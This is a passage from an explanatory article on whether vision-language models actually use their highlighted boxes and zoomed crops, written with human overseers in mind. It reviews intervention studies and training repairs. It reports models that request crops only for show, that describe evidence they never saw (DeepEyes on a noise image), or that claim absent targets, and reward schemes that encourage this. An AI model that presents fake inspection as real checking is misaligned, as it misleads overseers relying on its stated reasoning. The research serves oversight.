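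The radiologists don't seem to have checked the explanations very strictly. They adopted a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% when it didn't. They may have already known the answer. In the published example, the reasoning mostly repeats findings from the case description, so a reader could follow it without looking at the scan.

### When an accurate explanation misleads

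A correct explanation can lead users to agree with a wrong AI answer, as *Fool Me Once* (2024) found when it compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting. It also found that explanations with many errors lowered performance when the AI was right. An accurate box can therefore mislead doctors if the diagnosis beside it is wrong, and models such as GRIT often mark the correct region and then misread it.

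Other evidence is more encouraging. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions using saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI's output. With the maps, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the AI's answer alone, and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Saliency maps may help more with finding lesions than with naming diseases, because a radiologist can check whether the coloured area contains a lesion. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations helped clinicians reject wrong advice in some studies, but in others clinicians relied on the AI too much, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

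In both chest X-ray experiments with boxes, people prepared the advice, and in the larger one radiologists drew the boxes to resemble the output of a capable system. ExGra-Med's boxes are much less accurate. A doctor might notice that they are misplaced and distrust the diagnosis. This would help the doctor catch a wrong diagnosis but could also lead them to reject a correct one. The doctor would do better to check ExGra-Med's description, since that is the step that changed the diagnosis when the researchers replaced it.

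## Zooming into the image: do the returned crops affect the answer?

In Le-Duc and colleagues' brain-scan experiments, the model did better when a region was highlighted on the image than when it got the coordinates as text. Crop-and-zoom tools also present a region as image input, but the model chooses the region and software enlarges it. An overseer can judge whether the enlarged picture shows the right thing, but needs to run an intervention to find out whether it affected the answer.

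### One crop, step by step

One of the test questions that Wang and colleagues use in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* asks whether a glove is made of rubber, cotton, kevlar or leather. A model with a crop tool handles it like this:

1. The model receives the whole photograph as image tokens, along with the question and instructions for the tool.
2. It writes some reasoning and then a request with the coordinates of a box around the glove.
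3. Software cuts that region out of the original file, enlarges it and returns it as a new picture.
4. The encoder and adapter turn the crop into more image tokens, which join the sequence after the request.
5. The model continues writing, and either requests another crop or answers.

A crop can give the model detail that resizing removed from the full image. Gemma 3, for example, takes input of 896 by 896 pixels, so a label 45 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 10 pixels. A crop of the area around the label can keep its full width of 45 pixels.

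The image tokens of the whole photograph stay in the sequence too, so the direct path remains open.

### What OpenAI's o3 showed its users

The current wave of these models began in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate a picture while reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), this approach reached 95.7% on V\*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in large photographs. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls and could misread a picture even when the tool calls were useful.

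In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user uploaded a photograph of a notebook and asked what was written on it. ChatGPT displayed a series of pictures labelled "Analyzed image", with short first-person passages between them. According to these passages, the model found that the writing was upside down, cropped the lower part of the photograph and rotated the crop. A user could check the transcription against the displayed crop.

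That display let people check whether o3 had looked in a sensible place, but not whether the crop had affected the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see the probabilities o3 and o4-mini assign to their words, or swap a returned crop for another. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT, and newer closed models may show more or less of this process.

### Three routes to the answer

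Wang and colleagues therefore tested six open models. Their causal graph has three routes from the photograph and question to the answer:

- the direct path, which needs no tool;
- the route through the crop, in which the model requests a region and the returned picture informs the answer;
- the route through the request alone, in which asking for a crop changes the answer whatever the picture shows.

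The last route is easy to overlook. When a model writes "let's zoom in on the rubber glove to confirm", it adds a sentence that favours the answer "rubber". It may also become more confident because it appears to have checked. The researchers designed three interventions to separate the effects of these routes.

### Turning the tool off

They first ran each model with and without its crop tool. This is how many percentage points of accuracy the tool added on four benchmarks that test fine detail:

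| Model | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Thyme | +3.0 | +3.6 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +3.6 | −0.4 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | 0.0 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +5.0 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |

DeepEyes requested about one crop per question on V\* and gained nothing from it. Mini-o3, which has the same base model, improved from 33.7% to 55.0% on VisualProbe.

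Turning the tool off also changed the models' system prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crops. Thyme, which crops by writing Python code, scored 3 points higher on V\* with the tool available, even though it cropped the image for at most about one question in ten. When the researchers replaced its crops with random ones, its score fell by only 1 point. Most of Thyme's gain on V\* probably came from the prompt or from chance, since 3 points on this benchmark amount to about six questions.

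### Replacing every crop

In the second intervention, the models could request crops as usual, but the software returned a random region of the same photograph, cut to the same shape as the requested crop, and the models continued from that. The table below shows the results on V\*. The last two columns give accuracy when the researchers forced an answer at the limit of 12 calls, and accuracy with no tool.

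| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that reached the limit | Random crops, forced answer | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | – | 83.3% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | – | 81.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 69.6% | 82.0% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops. In a variant of the test, the model wrote that rubber was a common material for gloves like the one in the image and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The software returned coloured noise instead of the crop. DeepEyes then described a smooth, pliable texture, as if it had carefully inspected a real crop, and answered "rubber".

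Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models behaved very differently. They often wrote that the returned picture didn't match the request, then repeated the request. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and most of its runs reached the limit without an answer and were counted as wrong. The researchers therefore added the forced-answer control, which recovered much of the loss for the Qwen models but still left Qwen3-VL-8B 18.1 points below its normal accuracy and Mini-o3 51.2 points below.

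Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining loss as a sign that the models lacked useful visual evidence, but allow that other reactions may contribute. The last column suggests that these other reactions matter more. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 84.2% right with no crops, so lacking useful crops should lower its accuracy by about 7 points. The other 11 points it lost presumably come from misleading random crops or a long history of failed requests. The same subtraction for Mini-o3 leaves about 46 of its 51 lost points unexplained by missing evidence. These estimates are rough because the prompts differed.

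Completely black crops hurt Qwen3-VL-8B less, and it still got 61.8% right. In the glove example, it wrote an apology for a technical problem with the image, described the glove from the original photograph and chose rubber. The direct path worked as a fallback when the crop had obviously failed. The model more often kept searching when a crop looked plausible but showed the wrong place.

So the returned pictures strongly affect what Mini-o3 and the Qwen models do next. But an intervention that sends a model into a loop of repeated requests can't show how much a normal answer depends on a normal crop.

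### Replacing one crop

In the third intervention, the researchers avoid the loop by changing a single crop and then immediately stopping the run. They add the marker that opens an answer and read the probability the model gives each option letter. The gap $g$ is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

They measure the gap before the request, after the real crop and after a random crop, with the text and the request unchanged. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the rise with the real crop minus the rise with the random one:

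$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before a request, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one. The real crop raises the gap by 0.5 and the random crop raises it by 0.1, so VEG is 0.4. Subtracting the random crop's rise removes the effect of the request itself. The researchers average over three random crops to reduce noise.

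These are the averages over all calls on V\*. Two of the differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Model | Rise with the real crop | Rise with a random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes becomes much more confident in the right answer after a crop, but a crop of some other part of the photograph produces 87% of that increase. Part of the increase may come from how it is measured. DeepEyes normally crops before answering, so it could be unusually uncertain when made to answer before the crop. That would inflate both increases equally and leave VEG unaffected.

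For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop has no effect on average, and the whole rise depends on what the crop shows. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, however, the model's VEG averaged −0.20, so the requested crop left it further from the right answer than a random one would have. Such a crop is misleading, but because the model used it, an overseer who inspects it may find the source of the error.

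Later crops were also less useful. Mini-o3's VEG averaged 0.104 for the first crop, 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 after that.

### Crops requested when the answer is already clear

VEG can be low even when a model doesn't ignore its crops. The gap can't exceed 1, so if it is already 0.97 before the request, even a perfect crop can raise it by only 0.03. A random crop usually won't change such a confident answer much either. The gaps after the real and random crops are then almost equal, and VEG is near zero, however clearly the real crop shows the glove. VEG could be larger only if the random crop made the model less confident.

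Wang and colleagues call a request saturated if the gap before it is above 0.95. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests, 64% were saturated, and their average VEG was about zero. The other requests averaged 0.55, which is very large given that the gap can't exceed 1. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore relies heavily on its crops when it is unsure, but it is already confident when it makes most of its requests.

DeepEyes can't be excused in the same way. Only 37% of its requests were saturated, and VEG averaged just 0.10 for the rest.

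Even for a saturated request, the model may have used the crop to confirm its answer. A random crop can't show whether the model would have changed its answer, because it is irrelevant to the question and doesn't contradict that answer. To test this, the software would have to return a crop in which the glove is leather.

### Sorting whole runs

The researchers then sorted each run into one of four groups, applying these rules in order:

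1. If the model requested no crop, the run is "no call".
2. If the gap was above 0.95 before the first request, or no crop in the run had a VEG of at least 0.01, it is "calling without looking".
3. If the model went on requesting crops after the gap had passed 0.95, or used up its 12 calls, it is "looking without planning".
4. Any other run is "calibrated".

A group's contribution to the tool's overall gain is its share of runs multiplied by its average gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated runs made up 20.9% of the total and gained 36.2 points on average, so they contributed 7.6 points. This is more than the overall gain of 6.9 points because the other groups lost a little.

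| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Gain from the tool | Part from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

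The average gain is real, but it comes mostly from a minority of runs, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the illusion of visual tool-use. On HR-Bench-4K, the calibrated share was again small for DeepEyes (4.9%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (10.1%) and larger for Mini-o3 (42.8%). Changing the 0.95 threshold moved Mini-o3's share on V\* between 33.0% and 52.4%, but calibrated runs remained the model's largest source of gain at every threshold of 0.90 or higher.

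The finding is convincing for Qwen3-VL-8B but weaker for Mini-o3. Mini-o3 gained fairly similar amounts in calibrated runs (7.3 points), runs labelled "calling without looking" (5.5) and runs labelled "looking without planning" (5.9). If the crops in the "calling without looking" runs had no effect on the answers, those 5.5 points must have come from the prompt or from chance differences between runs.

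The sorting is also partly circular. VEG measures movement towards the right answer, and a run counts as calibrated only if some crop produced such movement, so calibrated runs were always likely to end in the right answer.

The label "calling without looking" is also too broad for an overseer's purposes. A run whose only crop pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer has a best VEG below 0.01, so the rules give it this label even though the crop influenced the model. Only about 9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V\* ended with a wrong answer, so such runs can't account for much of its 70.7% rate for this label, but they are the ones an overseer would most want to find.

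The largest gain in the study, Mini-o3's 21.3 points on VisualProbe, also lies outside the sorting, because models write free answers there and have no option letters to compare. The researchers tried a substitute based on the probability the model assigned to the words of the right answer. It showed a similar contrast between the models, but the values varied so widely that the researchers didn't apply the same thresholds.

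### What models learn from training with a crop tool

A model trained to use crops may improve for reasons unrelated to the crops. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished gains due to cropping from other gains by testing two models at 21 points during training, each time with and without the crop-and-zoom tool. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no earlier training with the tool, while Qwen3-VL-8B did. The reward depended only on the final answer.

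At any point $t$ in training, the improvement with the tool splits into two parts:

$$f_{\text{with}}(t) = f_{\text{without}}(t) + \Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$$

Here $f_{\text{without}}$ is the improvement when the tool is off, and $\Delta_{\text{tool}}$ is the change in the advantage that the tool gives. If a model goes from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 52% to 65% with it, the 13-point improvement with the tool consists of the 10 points the model also gains without it and a 3-point increase in the tool's advantage, from 2 points to 5.

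Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of the two parts over all of training and put the tool's share at 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. These shares count losses as well as gains. Qwen3-VL's advantage from the tool shrank during training, so its 0.22 doesn't mean that crops produced 22% of its improvement.

They also trained both models in the same way without any crops. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with crops. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Training with crops evidently did not improve how well the models performed without them.

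To see how training changed the use of the tool, the researchers counted the questions that each model got wrong without the tool but right after a crop, and those it got right without the tool but wrong after a crop. Training made crops less harmful, but not much better at correcting wrong answers. The number of corrected answers rose early and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, while for Qwen3-VL it fell, partly because there were fewer wrong answers left to correct. On the questions that the models still couldn't answer without the tool, crops helped little more at the end of training than at the start.

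Describing the tool in the prompt can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't use it. Before training, describing the tool but forbidding its use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 48.4% to 42.6% and Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 40.0%. This is another reason to be careful with comparisons that switch the tool on and off, since the prompt changes too.

### Drawings, highlights and altered pictures

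In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of visual actions, including on closed models. The models could ask for highlights, auxiliary lines, labels and crops, and a separate image editor returned the edited picture. The 1,200 problems included diagrams, computer-generated 3D scenes and real-world images. To exclude problems that don't need a picture, the researchers removed any that a model could usually solve from a written description.

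Each model was tested under four conditions. It reasoned in text alone, planned visual actions that were not carried out, received the edited pictures, or received pictures in which the editor had deliberately changed something relevant to the question.

| Model | Text only | Actions planned | Pictures returned | Altered pictures returned | Answers that differed between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
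| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

The edited pictures seldom helped, and GPT-5.5 did clearly better without them. A judge model rated the edit requests 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for relevance, but the editor often carried them out badly, for example by marking the wrong object, and scored only 0.59 to 0.63.

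Altering the pictures lowered average accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, but the effect varied widely by image type. In the 3D scenes, average accuracy across the four models fell from 63.6% to 50.0%, while on diagrams and real-world images it hardly changed. In one 3D scene, altered markings changed o3's count of objects from 2 to 5. The models can therefore depend on a returned picture even when such pictures don't make them more accurate.

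The last column of the table overstates this dependence, because two ordinary runs of the same model would also disagree on some questions, especially when the answers are free text. The alterations also varied in quality. When people checked 120 of them, 43% had a serious flaw, such as failing to change anything relevant. On the other 68, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, a net loss of six questions.

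Yan and colleagues also tested whether this dependence can be detected in the models' text. A judge model rated how much each model's later reasoning used the returned picture. In 3D scenes, altering the picture lowered scores by 3.5 points where the judge found no use of it and by 15.5 points where it found clear use, so the wording helped indicate how much the answer depended on the picture. Real-world images showed no such pattern.

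The results don't show how GPT-5.5 or Gemini use crops in their own products, because an outside editor produced the pictures from instructions the researchers wrote.

### What an overseer can learn by looking at crops

Wrong crops are easy to spot and common among failures. Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the cropping tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong after requesting a crop. In 52 of them, the crop showed the wrong place. In 37, it contained enough evidence for a person to answer correctly, and in the other 10 it showed the right place but the detail was hard to make out. Almost half of these wrong answers therefore came with a correctly placed crop, so an overseer has to check the crop's content as well as its location.

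Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL each got some questions right only after a crop. People and Gemini 3 Pro both judged that the crop had helped in the way it would help a person in 93.0% of these cases for Qwen3-VL, but in only 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. In more than a third of its cases, then, Qwen2.5-VL's answer improved without a clear reason in the picture.

The text before the crop request is another clue to whether the crop affects the answer. In about 58% of the runs that Wang and colleagues labelled "calling without looking", the model had already stated its final answer before it requested the crop, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. An overseer can see this without access to the model's probabilities. It is only a hint, since a model may state a guess and then use the crop to check it.

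Using another model to check the steps doesn't work well yet. For *What, Whether and How?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled each step in 1,206 runs by models that crop and zoom. They marked 41.2% of the steps as incorrect, for reasons that included misread colours, failed tool calls and steps that continued after the answer was settled. The best open model tested as a judge classified 41.7% of the steps correctly, against 83.6% for people. Labelling every step "correct" would have scored 52.8%. Many of the judges caught fewer than one in twenty of the failed tool calls. Most of the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

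## Rewarding models for requesting useful crops and using them

Reinforcement learning taught DeepEyes to request a crop for nearly every question, but the model answered just as well when Wang and colleagues returned random crops. Several research groups have tried to correct this through training. Their methods may produce better crops, make answers depend more on the crops, or raise accuracy without doing either.

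### Wrong text does more damage than wrong crops

Liu and colleagues measured two effects in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. The textual effect is the change in accuracy when GPT-4o plants one error in the model's reasoning and the crops stay the same. The visual effect is the change when software replaces each crop with a region that barely overlaps it (an IoU below 0.1) and the text stays the same:

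$$\text{TE} = \text{acc}(\text{altered text, real crops}) - \text{acc}(\text{real text, real crops})$$

$$\text{VE} = \text{acc}(\text{real text, wrong crops}) - \text{acc}(\text{real text, real crops})$$

On V\*, the planted errors lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner, while the wrong crops lowered it by only 1.0 and 1.6. On HR-Bench, which uses very large images (4K and 8K), wrong crops changed each model's accuracy by less than a point. None of the effects of wrong crops was statistically significant.

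Altering the text is a stronger intervention than substituting a crop of an unrelated region. GPT-4o was told to pick a wrong value from the answer options and use it consistently, so the altered text supports a particular wrong answer. The unrelated crop doesn't favor any answer, and the model still has the whole photograph.

Keeping the text fixed can also hide part of a crop's influence. If a model looks at a crop, writes "the glove is leather" and answers from that sentence, the sentence remains when the crop is replaced. Wang and colleagues' test avoids this because the model writes new text after each random crop. Neither model lost much in that test either, so the diagnosis seems right for both.

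### What the crops contained

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops. Crops counted as relevant if they supported everything the model's answer claimed, and as sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone. On V\*, DeepEyes's crops were relevant for 50.0% of the questions and sufficient for 59.4%. Pixel-Reasoner's were relevant for 26.2% and sufficient for 41.0%. People who labelled the same crops agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time.

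DeepEyes still answered 89.0% of these questions correctly, so it was right without sufficient crops on at least 29% of them. Pixel-Reasoner was right without sufficient crops on at least 46%. DeepEyes's crops covered only 0.7% of the photograph on average and often missed part of the evidence, while Pixel-Reasoner's covered about 10% and often included a lot of unrelated material.

### Paying for content instead of presence

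Liu and colleagues blame the rewards, which encouraged these models to include crops whatever the crops showed. When a model can answer an easy question from the whole photograph, a useless crop earns it as much as a good one. Their repair, Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, adds a reward for what the crops contain:

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar{n}}{n}$$

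The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. It works like the description reward in Vision-SR1, with crops in place of text. The minimality reward $r_m$ is higher for smaller crops. It compares $n$, the number of image tokens that a response's crops add, with $\bar{n}$, the average over all responses to the same question. If the average is 400 tokens, a response with sufficient crops of 200 tokens gets a bonus of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and one with sufficient crops of 800 tokens gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Insufficient crops get no bonus, however small they are.

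To compare rewards, the researchers trained the same starting model in four ways. These are the results on V\*:

| Reward | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Area cropped, as a share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% |
| Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages tool use | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% |
| SCCM without minimality | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% |
| SCCM | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% |

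Encouraging tool use made the crops worse, as expected from Liu and colleagues' account. Without the minimality reward, the model learned to request the entire photograph twice, so an overseer could not tell from the crops where the evidence was. GPT-4o also answered fewer questions from these whole photographs than from the small crops, presumably because the details were harder to see.

These matched runs show that the reward affects what the crops contain. The idea that the reward also explains why models ignore their crops is still a hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues report the visual effect only for the finished SCCM model.

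### Did the answers depend more on the crops?

Liu and colleagues used Pixel-Reasoner as their main baseline. It is the closest available "before" model, but its developers trained it separately and on different questions.

| Pixel-Reasoner → SCCM | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient crops | 41.0% → 75.9% | 41.6% → 51.4% | 34.0% → 44.7% |
| Visual effect, in points | −1.6 → −3.7 | −0.1 → −0.6 | −0.6 → −1.7 |
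| Textual effect, in points | −8.2 → −17.8 | −4.5 → −17.8 | −3.2 → −16.9 |
| Accuracy | 85.9% → 91.1% | 71.8% → 72.5% | 69.9% → 71.3% |

The crops improved, and the choice of training questions doesn't explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained a second SCCM model on Pixel-Reasoner's questions, 75.1% of its crops on V\* were sufficient.

The visual effect also grew but stayed small. On V\*, wrong crops now reduced the number of correct answers by about seven instead of three. That drop was statistically significant, but the average drops on the two HR-Bench sets were not. Replacing the crops with noise lowered the V\* score by 3.1 points, and masking only the evidence inside them lowered it by 2.6 points. Both drops were larger than Pixel-Reasoner's, but neither was significant.

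The textual effect grew by much more. On V\*, the visual effect was about a fifth of the textual effect both before and after the repair, so the crops didn't gain influence relative to the text. Some of the text's greater influence may come from the crops, if the model now writes down what they show. Testing this would require letting the model write new text after a wrong crop.

The reward has the same gap as Vision-SR1's, because a model that requests a perfect crop but doesn't use it still gets the full bonus.

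### Rewarding each crop separately

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that crops by writing Python code. After each piece of code runs, a judge model receives the question and the returned picture, without the code or the reasoning, and scores whether the picture offers any useful evidence. The average score over all tool calls is added, with a smaller weight, to the reward for a right answer. This requirement is weaker than sufficiency, because a crop of one relevant object earns the reward even if the question compares two objects.

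Hou and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly on V\* and counted how often at least one crop contained an object the question asked about. The share was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. They report that CodeV's share across V\* and HR-Bench 4K was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of other models that use crops.

The full reward improved accuracy modestly. When the same starting model was trained with a reward for answers alone, it averaged 67.5 on perception benchmarks and 51.2 on reasoning benchmarks, and it drifted towards reasoning in text without using the tool. With the full reward, the averages were 69.7 and 54.2. With a different judge model, GPT-5-nano, they were 68.7 and 52.4, so some of the gain depends on the judge.

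### Can the models read their own crops?

A later test casts doubt on how well CodeV reads the crops it receives. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's first crop on V\* with either a correct crop or a random one that didn't show the target. They then checked whether the model's next piece of text contained a claim to see the target. The last row shows the results for their own model, FaithTwI.

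| Model | Denied a target that was there | Claimed a target that wasn't there | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes almost always described the target as visible and CodeV almost always described it as not visible, so an overseer can learn very little about the crop from their text. Zhao and colleagues' test, which they call a test of faithfulness, measures whether the text about the crop is accurate. As they point out, it doesn't measure the crop's effect on the final answer.

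They also had people label some of the models' own first crops. The target appeared in 67.5% of CodeV's crops and 66.3% of DeepEyes's, a much smaller difference than Hou and colleagues found. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Hou and colleagues counted every crop, but only for questions the model answered correctly. Still, CodeV's advantage in choosing crops may be smaller than its developers' figures suggest.

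### Training on questions that need a crop

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see when the problem appeared. Over 80 training steps, the model's accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the rate at which it claimed to see an absent target rose from 51.7% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training questions cause the problem, because as the model improves, it can answer more of them from the whole photograph and earn the reward without reading the crop. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, since a reward for right answers can teach a model to use crops only if it needs them to answer correctly.

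They therefore select training questions by comparing the current model's accuracy with and without a correct crop:

$$\text{acc}(\text{photograph and correct crop}) - \text{acc}(\text{photograph alone}) \ge \delta$$

The researchers drop a question if the model already answers it reliably from the photograph, or if even the correct crop doesn't help. They repeat this check throughout training, and about 23% of the questions they check pass. They use the correct crop only to select questions, so the model has to find the right region on its own during training. The model also gets a small bonus for answering correctly without a crop, on questions it can often answer that way.

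When Zhao and colleagues removed selection but kept the bonus, the model almost stopped requesting crops, and its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K was 71.5%, compared with 77.3% with selection.

Selection had a much smaller effect on the model's ability to read crops. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 1,000 worked examples in which the text after each crop describes it and states whether the target is visible. Without these examples, the final model reported an absent target as visible 96.3% of the time. With the examples but without selection and the bonus, the rate was 7.4%, compared with 2.2% for the full method. The worked examples therefore account for most of the improvement. They directly supervise the model's reasoning, although Zhao and colleagues write that a model can learn faithful crop use without such supervision.

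The evidence that FaithTwI uses its crops is better than the evidence for the other repairs. Before reinforcement learning, access to the cropping tool lowered its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 68.8% to 62.4%. Afterwards, access raised it from 71.5% to 77.3%. The tool added little more than a point for DeepEyes and CodeV on the same benchmark. Human annotators found that when the first crop showed the wrong region, FaithTwI detected the error and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. The crops improved as well, with 90.9% of its own first crops containing the target in the same labelling exercise.

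None of these tests gives the model a crop that supports a different answer. Doing so would show more directly whether the model's answer depends on the crop.

### Removing the evidence from the picture

DeFacto, the model from Xu and colleagues that learned to answer "unknown" when they covered the evidence, displays boxes instead of requesting crops. Its training also includes a reward for the boxes, which rises with their overlap with the evidence and falls with their overlap with irrelevant regions:

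$$R_{\text{box}} = \beta_{+}\, \overline{\text{IoU}}_{\text{evidence}} - \beta_{-}\, \overline{\text{IoU}}_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

The bars denote averages over the model's boxes. When the evidence is covered, this reward does not apply, and the model is rewarded only for the answer and its format.

Training requires the location of the evidence in about 100,000 images, too many to label by hand. A VLM therefore lists what each question refers to, such as "man's shirt", and a detector finds it. Any detector error makes the reward inaccurate.

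DeFacto's boxes were better than those of DeepEyes and GRIT. The masking tests suggested that its answers depended more on the right part of the picture, though not necessarily on the boxes it displays.

### Rewarding attention

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards attention and involves no crops at all. In the first stage of training, the model processes one special token before it reasons, and the training pushes about 80% of that token's attention onto the image tokens inside boxes around the evidence. If $s$ is the share of attention inside the boxes, the penalty is

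$$\mathcal{L} = -0.8 \log s - 0.2 \log(1 - s)$$

which is smallest when $s = 0.8$.

The second stage covers the evidence and measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for each word of its response. Words with large changes count as vision-dependent. A right answer gets a bonus if the model's attention to the image is more than twice as high for these words as for the others. Attention to any part of the image counts, including parts outside the marked regions.

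With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 47.9 over seven benchmarks and the full method averaged 51.3. Of the 3.4-point gain, 0.7 came from extra training examples, 0.6 from the special token and 2.1 from the attention bonus.

The paper attributes the gain to better use of what the model sees. It measures this by having Gemini 3 Flash list the visual facts needed for each problem, then check which ones the model stated and which of those it used consistently in its reasoning.

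| | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Facts both stated and used | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| After *Faithful-MR1* training | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

The third column, calculated here from the first two, hardly changed because the trained model used a larger share of the facts it stated but stated fewer facts. Its much higher accuracy must have come mostly from something else, such as better mathematics or more reliable final answers.

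An overseer gains little from this method, because the special token displays nothing and the bonus for attending to the image while reasoning encourages the model to use the image directly.

### Training the zoom into the model

The opposite course is to keep the benefit of zooming and drop the crops. Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Zooming without Zooming* with region-to-image distillation, which uses zoomed images during training to teach a model to answer from the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues compare the resulting model, ZwZ-7B, with others built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

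| Model | Requests crops | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 78.5% | 67.9% | 42.5% |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 85.6% | 72.6% | 46.6% |
| CodeV | Yes | 84.8% | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| FaithTwI | Yes | 90.1% | 77.3% | 56.8% |

ZwZ-7B beats DeepEyes and CodeV on all three benchmarks without showing which part of the image it used. Training meant to teach DeepEyes to use crops also raised its accuracy without the cropping tool by 11 points.

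What an overseer loses through distillation depends on the model being replaced. An overseer can learn so little about DeepEyes's answers from its crops and its comments on them that removing both might even prevent some misplaced trust. FaithTwI's crops usually show the right object, and the model usually describes them correctly, so removing them would take away images in which an overseer could spot a misread label.

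Keeping the crops doesn't consistently give higher accuracy, so a developer interested only in scores could reasonably choose a model with or without them. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the base model, FaithTwI leads on V\*, HR-Bench 8K and ZoomBench, but a distilled model that never zooms scores higher on HR-Bench 4K, at 87.8% to FaithTwI's 86.2%.

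## Robots that write a plan before moving

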